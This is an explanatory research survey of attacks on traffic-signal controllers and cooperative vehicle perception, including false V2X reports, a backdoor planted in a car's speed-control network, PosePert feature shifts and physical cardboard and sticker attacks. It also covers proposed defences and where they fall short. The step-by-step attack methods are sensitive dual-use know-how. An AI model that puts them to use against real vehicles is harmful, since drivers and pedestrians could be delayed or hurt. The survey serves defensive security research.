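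Chen and colleagues took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic under the default settings and tried every false arrival time and phase in each. The most damaging choice raised the estimated total delay by an average of 68.1%, which more than cancels I-SIG's benefit. If ordinary signals cause a delay of 100, I-SIG reduces it to 73.4, and the attack raises it to 73.4 × 1.681 = 123.4.

I-SIG was vulnerable because it planned only two stages ahead, which gave each phase just one turn. If a vehicle reported a very late arrival, the program extended the green to serve it, because the plan contained no later turn. With five stages, the program could postpone the late vehicle, and the best attack added only 11.5% to the delay. But the roadside computer was slow, and planning even three stages took it more than three seconds. The developers considered that too risky because the whole plan has to be ready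 within about five to seven seconds.

I-SIG has a second weakness while many cars still lack V2X radios. It finds the connected vehicle stopped farthest from the lights and assumes the lane is full up to that point, with one vehicle every 6.56 metres. A single false report of a car stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane therefore adds about 30 vehicles to the plan.

The researchers then simulated a real intersection for an hour, using traffic they had filmed and counted there, and attacked every planning decision. This time they measured the delay from the simulated vehicles' movements. The table shows how much the total delay increased.

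| Vehicles with V2X | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 5% |
| 75% | 62% | 182% |
| 50% | 64% | 193% |
| 25% | 46% | 133% |

Planning more stages ahead solved the first problem but made the second worse. A five-stage plan may leave some real vehicles for a later turn, and the attacker can delay them again when the program makes its next plan. Queues in the left-turn lanes then spilled over and blocked the lanes going straight. During the resulting jam on one approach, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

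### How much of the exposure comes from deep learning

I-SIG shows that a signal controller doesn't need a neural network to be vulnerable to false reports. Both I-SIG and the learned controllers act on unconfirmed reports, and an attacker can do considerable damage to either without calculating gradients. The percentages for Cologne and I-SIG aren't comparable because the intersections, attackers and measures of delay differ. A direct comparison would give the same false queues to a learned controller and to a simple rule that favours the longest queue. Saleh and colleagues compared their controller only with fixed timing, which ignores reports.

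Deep learning makes the fault harder to find and correct. Chen and colleagues could trace the largest delays to one setting, change it and measure the improvement. A neural network has no such setting for an engineer to look up. Operators can test it with false reports and retrain it, but these tests cover only the reports they thought to try.

Backdoors exploit this difficulty. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted one in a network that controls a car's speed, not a traffic signal. When drivers follow one another around a ring road, small variations in speed grow into waves of stopping and starting. A single automated car can smooth out these waves, and the researchers trained a network to do this among 21 vehicles on a simulated 230-metre ring.

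They then retrained the network on 80,000 normal examples and 800 examples that linked a trigger to a harmful action. The trigger is a combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The attacker must supply or tamper with the network beforehand, but can then activate the backdoor just by driving in front of the car. V2X signatures don't prevent this, because the speeds and the gap are real.

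One trigger caused congestion. When the car in front slowed slightly, to 3.64 m/s, the automated car braked at 2.1 m/s², whereas the original network would have made it accelerate gently. The car sped up again about five seconds later, and stop-and-go waves had returned within half a minute of the first trigger. Another trigger caused a crash, which the attacker could use for an insurance claim. When the car in front was 2.2 metres ahead and moving more slowly, the automated car accelerated and hit it within a second. The cars crashed in all 20 simulated runs, though the speed difference was only about 9 km/h.

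Without the trigger, the altered network performed almost as well as the original, with a total reward of 468.2 compared with 469.2. Two standard detection methods, which look for unusual groups among the training examples, failed to separate the triggers from normal data. Both also need those examples, which a buyer of the finished network might not have. The same technique might work on a signal controller, with a particular set of queue lengths as the trigger, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

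### Remaining limits and defences

The harm measured in the signal experiments is delay. The learned controller in Cologne can choose only among phases without conflicting movements, so no false report can give green to two crossing streams. I-SIG's hardware also enforces a minimum and a maximum length for each green. These limits prevent the most dangerous outcome but not jams, such as the blocked approaches in the I-SIG simulation. A jam could delay an ambulance, but none of the experiments included one.

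The most direct defence is to compare the reports with data the attacker doesn't control. Chen and colleagues point out that many intersections already have vehicle detectors under the road at the stop line. If a report indicates 20 waiting vehicles but none crosses the detector during a green light, the report is probably false. A camera could also check the queue, since 20 vehicles at I-SIG's spacing would stretch about 130 metres. However, part of V2X's appeal is that a city could do without such equipment, and these checks depend on it.

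Saleh and colleagues propose a cheaper check on how fast a reported queue grows, but haven't tested it. If a lane can gain at most one vehicle every two seconds, a jump of 20 vehicles between decisions 10 seconds apart is impossible. An attacker could instead add five phantom vehicles per decision and reach 20 after 40 seconds. After that, the reported queue could rise and fall with the real one and still pass the check. The researchers also suggest training the controller on false reports, and argue that tests of any defence should use an attacker who adapts to it.

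*Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (Xiang, Niu and colleagues, 2021) combines empirical and analytical methods to detect congestion attacks on I-SIG. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) addresses a related problem, false data in route planning.

An operator who detects an attack also needs a safe alternative. False reports don't affect a fixed-time plan, but in the Cologne simulation the average wait was 38.9 seconds under such a plan and 28.4 seconds under the strongest inflation attack, so switching would have made delays worse. A better fixed plan might change that result, so operators would need to tune and test their fallback before relying on it.

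## Simulated driving: false shared perception and false safety messages

False queue reports at intersections mainly delay drivers. False data about nearby objects can do more harm, because a car may brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist or fail to brake for a real one. Cooperative perception lets a vehicle controlled by an attacker supply such data directly. Most experiments measure only how false data changes the list of detected objects, but two studies from 2026 also measure how it changes the movement of simulated cars.

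### What a dishonest vehicle can alter

Researchers call cooperative perception early fusion when vehicles share raw sensor data, intermediate fusion when they share learned features, and late fusion when they share finished detections. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, describe an attack on any of these systems with one formula. Without an attack, the receiving car's output is

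y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

and under attack it is

y′ = g(f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

Here V, A and X₁ to Xₙ are the sensor data of the victim, the attacker and the other vehicles. The function f turns the data into the form that the vehicles share, and g fuses all the contributions and detects objects. The attacker chooses only δ, the change to their own contribution, and can sign the altered contribution with valid credentials.

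Late fusion is the easiest to attack. A receiving car often gets several boxes for the same object, so it keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes those that overlap it. An attacker who sends a high-confidence box half a metre to the left of a real car can replace the correct box without knowing anything about neural networks.

In early fusion, vehicles share raw lidar data, so the attacker must fabricate points that look like real measurements. A simulator can produce such points, but Zhang and colleagues consider raw data too large to share in practice.

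Intermediate fusion is the hardest to attack because the attacker's changes must still have an effect after fusion and the rest of the detection network, and honest vehicles' features for the same spot counteract them. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues attacked, each vehicle's features form a grid over the road, seen from above, with 704 × 200 cells, each 40 centimetres wide. Each cell holds 64 numbers, for a total of about nine million.

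Most research and nearly all the attacks below concern intermediate fusion. However, according to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Europe's standard message for sharing perception lists objects the sender has detected. This is late fusion, so the difficulty of attacking features would not protect cars that rely on that message.

### Attacks on shared features, 2021 to 2025

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a system in which up to seven vehicles shared features. They started from real lidar recordings and simulated what other vehicles in the same scene would have measured. The attacker knew the network's weights and could change each feature by at most ε. The attacker used projected gradient descent (PGD) to lower the scores of detected objects and raise the scores of empty places, so the system missed real cars and detected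 cars that weren't there. The attack was untargeted, meaning the attacker didn't choose which objects to affect.

A lone attacker had less effect when more honest vehicles took part, because their features diluted the false ones.

For an attacker without the weights, changes designed on an ordinary surrogate network had almost no effect, because two networks trained for the same task can represent the same scene with entirely different features. Tu and colleagues therefore let the attacker record the features that the victim's network transmits. The attacker then trains the surrogate to produce features that a separate network can't distinguish from the recorded ones. Attacks designed on this surrogate transferred much better.

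Later attacks let the attacker choose which object to add or remove. In 2024, Qingzhao Zhang published an attack on early and intermediate fusion that adds a phantom vehicle or removes a chosen real one. Zhang also led the 2022 attack on trajectory prediction and the PosePert study described below. For intermediate fusion, the 2024 attack first simulates the lidar points of the false scene, then improves the resulting features with one PGD step per frame. SOMBRA, from 2025, removes objects from systems that use attention, a mechanism that sets how much weight each vehicle's features get at each location.

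Pretend Benign (PB), also from 2025, is designed to avoid notice. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLST* that it divides the road into regions according to how well the victim perceives them. PB leaves clear detections mostly intact, lowers the scores of real objects the victim is unsure about, and creates false detections in places the victim can barely see. The attacker needs the model's weights and some information about what the victim perceives, such as its confidence map.

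He and colleagues ran PB against Where2comm, a system in which vehicles save bandwidth by sending features only for the places that matter most. They measured average precision (AP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct; a perfect detector scores 1. Using PB, one attacking vehicle lowered AP from 0.91 to 0.37. Ordinary PGD lowered it to 0.04 but produced about 30 false detections per frame, compared with 2.65 for PB and 0.87 without an attack. Where2comm may make PB's task easier, because vehicles prioritize features from the same uncertain places that PB alters.

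A low AP doesn't show that the car would drive badly. Zhang and colleagues point out that blind spots tend to lie behind other vehicles, and in their example of PB the nearest false detection was more than 20 metres from the victim. An error several lanes away may never affect the car's path. An attacker who wants the car to brake has to alter something close to the car, where its own sensors can contradict the false data.

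### PosePert: shifting a real car

PosePert slightly shifts where the victim perceives a real vehicle to be. The false position overlaps the true one, so a simple comparison reveals little. The attacker needs the perception model's weights, which they can copy from their own car if all vehicles run the same model. They don't know the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software and can't access the other vehicles' current features.

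For each frame, the attacker's software does the following:

1. It places four imaginary lidars around the false position and computes where their rays would hit a car standing there.
2. It runs these points through the shared perception network to get the features of a car at that position.
3. It multiplies the features by a factor β (beta), between 1.2 and 3 depending on the model.
4. It adds a small correction from a neural network, PertNet, that the attacker has trained in advance.

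In the altered region, the attacker therefore sends β · f_spoof plus a correction of at most ε to each number, where f_spoof denotes the features from step 2.

The multiplication matters because honest vehicles report the car at its true position. If two honest vehicles and one attacker contributed features of equal strength, a plain average would favour the true position by two to one. Doubling the attacker's features would give the two positions equal weight. Too large a factor backfires, because the detector has never processed such strong features and draws distorted boxes.

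Zhang and colleagues first tested PosePert on single frames, using 300 cases from OPV2V, a simulated dataset, and 200 from V2X-Real, a dataset recorded by real instrumented vehicles. The attacker tried to shift a car's detected position by 0.5 to 2 metres in a random direction. An attack succeeded if the detected box and the false box had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5, where IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. PosePert succeeded in 75% to 94% of the OPV2V cases, depending on the fusion model, and in 76% of the V2X-Real cases.

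The measure can overstate success when the intended shift is short. If an attack aims to move a 4-metre car half a metre forwards but the detected box doesn't move, the detected and target boxes share 3.5 of 4.5 metres, which gives an IoU of 0.78. The comparison attack suggests that this inflates the results. Zhang and colleagues adapted their 2024 method to shift cars, and with one fusion model it was counted as successful in 14% of cases even though it left the average IoU unchanged. PosePert had a clearly larger effect in the same test, raising the average IoU from 0.32 to 0.59.

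The attack also worked between different lidar networks, with a success rate of 87.5% in a system that translates their features into a common form. Tu and colleagues had found that differences between networks protect the victim, but vehicles with different networks can cooperate only if something removes those differences.

### From half a metre to a false lane change

A single half-metre shift in a vehicle's detected position would hardly affect how the attacked car drives. PosePert's effect comes from the tracker, which estimates a vehicle's speed from its successive positions, and the predictor, which extends that path forward. If a car in the next lane drives straight ahead but its detected position drifts sideways by half a metre over 0.3 seconds, it appears to be moving sideways at 1.7 m/s. Extending that motion for two seconds would put the car 3.3 metres to the side, almost a full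 lane. A real tracker smooths out part of the drift, so the predicted shift would be smaller.

The attacker plans these shifts during the drive. At each frame, they observe the scene with their own sensors, predict how it will develop, and use a surrogate predictor to choose the next false positions. Each false position must be within 0.5 metres of the true one. The driven-vehicle attack in an earlier section also turns small shifts into wrong predictions, but here the attacker can stay at a distance and make another driver's car appear to swerve.

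Zhang and colleagues tested this on 102 recorded scenes from OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real, attacking three frames in each. They counted a scene as dangerous if the other vehicle's predicted path came within three metres of the victim, which they expect to trigger emergency braking. The table shows the share of dangerous scenes. In the first results column, the attacker knows the weights of the victim's predictor. In the second, they can only query it, and in the last, they design the attack on a different predictor.

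| Fusion model and data | Known predictor | Queries only | Different predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 24.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 46.1% | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 38.2% | 23.5% | 45.9% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The paper's headline range of 25% to 50% comes from the simulated dataset, OPV2V, and leaves out the attacker who can only send queries. On V2X-Real, which contains data from real vehicles, at most 11% of scenes became dangerous. Part of the difference may come from the traffic, since the predicted paths in V2X-Real normally stayed about seven metres from the victim, compared with 4.6 metres in OPV2V, so the attack had to move them farther. The OPV2V scenes also come from only 13 driving scenarios, and Zhang and colleagues kept only scenes with a moving vehicle close to the victim.

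Large prediction errors often did no harm. With AttFusion and a known predictor, the attack added an average of nine metres to the prediction error, but it moved the predicted path closer to the victim in only 45% of scenes. Some errors moved the path away from the victim, especially on curves or when the other vehicle crossed at a right angle. In other scenes, the tracker removed almost all of the shift.

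### When the simulated car can react

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator, to test whether the victim would brake. The victim detected objects, predicted their movement and controlled its own speed. The attacker was the only other cooperating vehicle.

The simulation tested two forms of the attack. In a move-in attack, the attacker makes a vehicle in the next lane appear to shift towards the victim's lane. The victim braked without cause on 9 of 12 roads (75%). Its speed fell by an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second, and in the worst case it slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h on a clear road. A driver following closely might not expect this and could hit the victim, but the simulation included no such collision.

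In a move-out attack, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the victim's lane, and the attacker makes it appear to be out of the way. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases. The time to collision (how long until the vehicles would touch at their current speeds) fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. Some of these runs ended in a crash, including two at about 13 km/h.

These are the strongest results on cooperative perception in this section because they include the car's reaction, but they come from very few runs. With 9 successes in 12 attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie between 43% and 95%, and with 4 in 10, between 12% and 74% (95% confidence intervals). Zhang and colleagues also report that the victim didn't always brake again when they repeated the attack on the same road. The speeds were low, and no honest third vehicle contributed features that might have weakened the attack. However,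 the victim's own lidar supplied data throughout and did not prevent the false braking.

The attack takes 36 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for a system that shares data ten times a second. But Zhang and colleagues measured this on a server with a powerful graphics processor, and a computer in an ordinary car may be slower.

### Why earlier defences miss small shifts

Some defences look for disagreement between vehicles. CAD, which Zhang's group published with the 2024 attack, has each vehicle map which parts of the road are occupied and raises an alarm if the fused result contradicts the maps over a large enough area. The paper gives this threshold as 2.7 m² in one passage and 1.7 m² in another. A phantom car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 7.2 m² of road that other vehicles report as empty. Shifting a real car's reported position half a metre sideways covers only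 2 m² of extra road, and shifting it half a metre forwards covers only 0.9 m². ROBOSAC tries different subsets of vehicles until their detections agree, but it treats two overlapping boxes as the same object.

Other defences compare features. LUCIA, published with SOMBRA, measures how much each vehicle's whole feature map differs from the others and gives outliers less weight. PosePert substantially changes only about 50 of the 140,800 cells, so it barely changes this measure. In one test, the attacker's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

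Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 5% of honest cases would trigger an alarm. In the tests with shifts of at most half a metre, CAD caught 5% to 13% of attacks, and LUCIA and a similar method, MADE, caught 4% to 8%. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch 5%. CAD caught 47% to 73% of attacks in the single-frame OPV2V cases, where shifts reached two metres.

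### PoseGuard

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, PoseGuard, examines individual objects:

1. It selects the objects whose predicted paths come close to the car's planned path.
2. It compares each one with what the car detects using only its own sensors, and drops those on which the two agree.
3. For the rest, it compares the vehicles' features in the small area around the object and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

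On OPV2V, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in the driving scenes, again with 5% false alarms. On V2X-Real, it detected 49% to 53%. It also raised an alarm in all 22 CARLA runs.

PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification in step 3 of the attack. Without amplification, the attacker's features have normal strength and PoseGuard misses most of them. The table shows single-frame results for the full attack and for a version without amplification or PertNet.

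| Fusion model and data | Simple version: success | Simple version: detected | Full attack: success | Full attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 41.7% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 67.7% | 15.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.3% | 98.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 58.0% | 9.0% | 76.0% | 80.5% |

An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could therefore accept a lower success rate and escape detection in 85% to 91% of cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that PoseGuard isn't a complete defence. But they ran the driving tests only with amplified features, so it is unclear how often the simple version would make a car brake. They also didn't train PertNet to limit the differences that PoseGuard measures, which an attacker who knew the defence would naturally try next.

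False alarms would also be a problem. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate means one false alarm every two seconds for each object that reaches the final check, if the frames are independent. PoseGuard's earlier steps remove many objects, but an object hidden from the car's own sensors would probably reach the final check every time, and detecting hidden objects is the main purpose of cooperative perception. The paper does not specify what the car should do after an alarm. If the car ignored the other vehicles' data, it would also miss real hazards that its own sensors can't detect.

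### Several attackers, and no trusted vehicle

LUCIA's method also gives more trust to vehicles whose features resemble the others', so several similar attackers can make one another seem trustworthy. Suppose the difference is 1 between an honest and a malicious vehicle and 0 between two vehicles of the same type. With one attacker among four vehicles, the attacker's average difference from the others is 1 and each honest vehicle's is 1/3. With two attackers among four, every vehicle's average is 2/3, so the scores can't distinguish attackers from honest vehicles.

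GLST, the defence by He and colleagues, keeps this comparison but adds two others. One measures how far each vehicle's features deviate from a consensus in places where the victim is uncertain, and the other compares the overall pattern in those places with the victim's own. The trust score is

t = 0.30 · t_global + 0.50 · t_local + 0.20 · t_structure

and the victim gives more weight to features from vehicles with higher scores. The table shows the AP on OPV2V when one to four vehicles carried out the PB attack.

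| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA is slightly better than GLST against one attacker but useless against more. GLST remains useful even against four attackers, a majority in any group of up to seven vehicles, because it treats the victim's own features as a trusted reference. It may therefore distrust an honest vehicle that reports something the victim can't see.

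He and colleagues tested GLST against PB and PGD, neither of which accounts for the defence, and the attackers worked independently. An attacker who knew how GLST works could add its trust score to the quantity that PB optimises, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't test small shifts like PosePert's. GLST's local comparison might detect these shifts better than LUCIA does, but only if the shifted car is in one of the places that GLST selects.

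Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drop the assumption that the victim's own data are correct, because an attacker might deceive its lidar with a laser. Their defence, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), uses the previous frame as its reference instead. It compares the two lists of detected objects by their Jaccard similarity:

J = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of objects in the two frames, and M is the number that match. With ten objects in each frame and nine matches, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it was around 0.8 in normal traffic and rarely above 0.3 under attack, so PRBI flags a possible attack when the similarity falls below 0.35.

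PRBI then splits the vehicles into two groups, computes the detections for each group separately, and compares both with the reference. A group passes only if it contains no effective attacker. If the groups were random, the chance that a group has no attackers would be roughly 1/2ᵏ for k attackers. PRBI can therefore estimate k from the share of checks that vehicles pass. For example, a share of one quarter suggests two attackers. In later frames, it puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each vehicle is honest. It eventually excludes vehicles that never pass a check.

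With five vehicles, PRBI identified every attacker and needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. When two of the five were attackers, it also wrongly excluded honest vehicles at a rate of 6%. The PGD attack lowered one fusion model's average precision from 80.7% to 17.0%, and PRBI raised it to 68.9%, compared with 56.4% for a car working alone. The results table shows that PRBI recovered between 79.4% and 86.9% of the precision lost to attacks, though the paper's abstract wrongly presents these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack. Identifying the attackers takes longer in larger groups, up to 500 frames for 20 vehicles.

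Yu and colleagues accept that PRBI will miss attacks that leave successive frames similar, because they argue that such attacks have little effect on perception. PosePert contradicts this. If one car out of ten moves by half a metre, its new box will probably still match the old one, and the similarity stays close to 1. Even if the car vanished, the similarity would be 9/10. PRBI would raise no alarm in either case, although a single vehicle in the wrong place can be enough to make a car brake or crash. In tests, PRBI caught all the attackers who paused between attacks, but Yu and colleagues didn't test one who deliberately kept the similarity above 0.35.

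Adversarial training is another possible defense. Tu and colleagues report that it stopped their feature attack almost completely, but only when the defender knew the kind of attack in advance.

### 76 false messages and their effects

Vehicles can also react to ordinary safety messages, which contain a few readable numbers instead of millions of features. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* tests 76 ways of falsifying these messages in a closed-loop simulation of traffic and radio. The receiving vehicles follow fixed rules and use no neural network. One rule sets a car's speed from the reported position and speed of the vehicle ahead. Another reacts to warnings of emergency braking, and a third to a possible collision at an intersection. If several rules set a speed at once, the emergency-braking rule has priority.

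The simulation ran for an hour with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 sent false data and another 150 obeyed the three rules. The researchers grouped the 76 attacks into nine suites and ran each suite separately, then all nine together. The table shows the number of speed commands triggered by falsified messages, counting each renewal as another command. The last column shows the number of collisions in which a vehicle was obeying such a command.

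| False information | Speed commands | Vehicles that received one | All collisions | Collisions during such a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position, or missing messages | 33 | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 3,925 | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 1,125 | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning rate | 221 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 1,194 | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Old or repeated data | 229 | 58 | 61 | 0 |
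| Floods of messages | 1,316 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 1,073 | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on warning functions | 211 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| All suites together | 514 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

Only false speeds clearly increased the number of collisions, by 39. There were 66 collisions without any attack, probably because the researchers switched off the simulator's own safe-speed check whenever a rule controlled a car. Each suite ran once, on the same traffic. If collisions were independent events, a count of 66 would typically vary by about eight in either direction, so the other changes, which ranged from −6 to +10, may be due to chance, but an increase of 39 is too large to explain that way.

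In one simulated crash, a stationary car falsely reported that it was travelling at 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind, which was almost at a standstill, therefore received a command to drive at 18 m/s. It accelerated and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 24 km/h. A radar or camera on the following car would have detected the obstacle, but the rule used only messages.

False emergency-braking warnings had almost no effect, leading to five commands in their own suite and two when all the suites ran together. The rule ignores events that aren't relevant to the receiving car's position, so an attacker has to be in the right place as well as send the right message. Flooding produced twice as many messages as most other attacks but no additional collisions.

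False vehicle dimensions left the number of collisions at 66, but close encounters, in which vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, rose from 794 to 861. An attack can therefore be harmful even if the number of collisions stays the same. The combined run, in which the same 374 attackers were split among 76 methods, also had 66 collisions, with 859 close encounters. Its collision count may be low because only a few dozen of the attackers would have falsified speeds.

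In the simulation, a false message also affected cars indirectly. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, so car A behind it began to move. Car A accurately reported its new speed, and within a second of the false message, car B had received that report and started moving too. Because car A's report was accurate, a misbehaviour detector in car B would have found nothing wrong with it.

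### Fixed rules and learned receivers

Both kinds of receiver can turn false data into dangerous movement. An attacker only had to write a wrong number into a message to fool the fixed rules. Shifting a car in fused features was harder, because the attacker needed the perception model's weights, a simulated lidar and a trained correction network, and had to finish within a fraction of a second. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) tests learned agents that exchange messages in simple simulated worlds, including a traffic junction. The most effective attacks there usually also required calculation to pick the best moment, victim and message.

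The fixed rules, however, make it easier for engineers to find the cause of a crash. They could trace the false speed from the message to the command to the crash, then add a check that a reported speed matches the change in position. PosePert leaves no single wrong number to find, so the defender has to decide whether a few thousand features are unusual. An attacker who keeps those features at a normal strength usually gets past PoseGuard.

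The results don't show which receiver is safer overall. The rule-based cars made their decisions without sensor data of their own, while the car in CARLA fused its own lidar data with the attacker's. The traffic, speeds and number of attackers also differed. A fair test would give both receivers the same sensors and the same false object. This is possible with late fusion because an object list can feed either a fixed rule or a neural network.

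## Trials with real vehicles and observations of deployed services

On a real road, false data has to pass through a camera, a lidar or a phone before it reaches a model, and the receiving system may include checks that research software lacks. In two studies, researchers tested attacks by placing physical objects in front of real cars. These studies used no V2X radios, so they concern only what a car's own sensors detect. Other researchers, and one artist, have fed misleading data to navigation services that the public uses.

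### Cardboard beside a parked car

The attacks on recorded trajectories required someone to drive an exact path. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead place a few small objects around a car parked at the roadside. When an automated car approaches in the next lane, its lidar also picks up points from the objects, and its detector draws the box around the parked car slightly in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. The trajectory predictor treats this error as movement and may forecast that the parked car will pull out. The automated car then plans to brake, accelerate or change lanes to avoid the parked car.

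Objects placed at random rarely have this effect, because the false path may point away from the automated car. A placement that works at one speed may fail at another, because the lidar then scans the parked car from different positions.

To deal with the changing speed, Lou and colleagues looked for the moment when an error matters most. They altered one of the five past states (position and heading) that the predictor receives and measured how close the parked car's predicted path came to the automated car's planned path. With the predictor AgentFormer, the average distance was 6.3 metres without an attack, 5.9 metres with the oldest state altered and 3.9 metres with the newest altered. With Trajectron++, altering the newest state reduced it to 2.7 metres. The attacker can therefore concentrate on a single point on the road, where the lidar's view of the objects is the same whatever the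 car's speed.

The objects can cause only certain errors. They mostly shift the detected box by less than a metre in each direction, and the errors in its heading fall into a few clusters, one of which turns the parked car almost back to front. The search for a good placement uses this fact and has two stages:

1. In the prediction-side attack, a program looks for an error in the parked car's position and heading that brings its predicted path as close as possible to the automated car's planned path. It uses PGD, averages the result over a range of speeds, and stays close to errors that real placements can cause.
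2. In location matching, the program compares these errors with the ones that a sample of placements produced. It picks the closest match and then tries nearby placements to improve it.

The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector, tracker and predictor. They also have to drive past the parked car beforehand with their own lidar, but they don't need the victim's data during the attack.

On 100 recorded scenes from nuScenes, up to 63% of the parked car's predicted paths crossed the automated car's planned path under the attack, which took 2,000 queries to the driving software. This share is reported as a "collision rate", although no cars collided in the test. When the attacker planned the placement on Trajectron++ but the automated car used AgentFormer, the rate was at most 31%.

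### The trial with a test car

For the physical trial, Lou and colleagues used a test car with a 32-beam lidar and a satellite receiver accurate to a few centimetres. They parked a Tesla Model 3 at the roadside and put two A3-sized sheets of cardboard on tripods beside it. They drove past once at 5 km/h to plan the placement, then tested it at about 5 and 10 km/h. A trial counted as a success if the attack moved the test car's planned path by more than a metre on average.

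| Placement of the cardboard | Parked car | Speed | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method | Left | 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Two-stage method | Left | 10 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Two-stage method | Right | 5 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Two-stage method | Right | 10 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Brute-force search | Left | 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Brute-force search | Left | 10 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Two-stage method, then moved 10 cm | Left | 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |
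| Two-stage method, then moved 30 cm | Left | 5 km/h | 1 of 5 |

Cardboard placed at random never succeeded, so location matters. The two-stage method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, which would put the true success rate between 68% and 99% if the trials were independent (95% confidence interval). But all 20 trials used the same parked car, with one arrangement of cardboard for each side. An attacker could avoid a placement error of 10 centimetres with a tape measure, but can't control the victim's position in its lane. The attack succeeded in only two or three of five trials when the test car drove a metre farther to one side.

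The test car recorded lidar and position data as it passed. The researchers ran the driving software on the recordings afterwards, so the software did not control the car during the trial. The emergency braking in the results is a manoeuvre that the software planned, not one that the car carried out.

The attack works mainly at one point on the road, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a car which brakes there may resume normal driving in the following frames. If the false prediction lasted half a second and the car braked at 6 m/s², it would slow by about 11 km/h. That could surprise a driver following closely in city traffic, but the trial's top speed was only 10 km/h. The perception system used only lidar, although Lou and colleagues suggest that specially shaped and textured objects could deceive a camera too.

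Their proposed defence checks whether a car could really have turned as far as the detector reports. Between two frames, its heading can change by at most

Δh = v · Δt · tan(θ) / L

where v is its speed, Δt is the time between the frames, θ is the largest steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. With the paper's values of 1 radian and 2.5 metres, a car moving at 2 m/s could turn by about 36 degrees in half a second, so an apparent reversal is impossible. The check flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes and, by replacing the impossible headings, lowered the collision rate from 40% to 25%. An attacker who knew about it could look for errors that leave the heading plausible, though there would be fewer to choose from.

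Among the other defences, adversarial training lowered the rate only to 35%. Adding randomness to the perception network and running it five times lowered the rate to 18%, but the extra computation could slow the car's reactions. PercepGuard, an existing defence that checks how an object's box changes over time, detected only 4 of the 400 attacks.

### Stickers tested on production cars

Lou and colleagues knew every model in their test car, but someone attacking a production car usually lacks that knowledge. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks under this condition in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 that recognise road signs with a camera and display them to the driver. The manufacturers don't publish their software, and the researchers agreed not to say which car gave which result.

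Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a neural network. None of the original papers had released code, so they rebuilt the attacks with help from the original researchers. They designed the stickers using two public networks and hoped that these would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs (one recognised both), which made five combinations of car and sign. Each attack was tested on every combination with stickers from each network, for a total of ten tests per attack.

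| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks in the original paper | Success on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Each test consisted of three runs, which always gave the same result. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car. FTE failed in every test, although in its original paper it had the best record and had also fooled an unnamed commercial car.

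Without stickers, every car recognised its signs in every run. But the researchers didn't test signs with random stickers of the same size, so they can't rule out that the one vulnerable car would have missed any stop sign with that much of its surface covered, regardless of the stickers' design.

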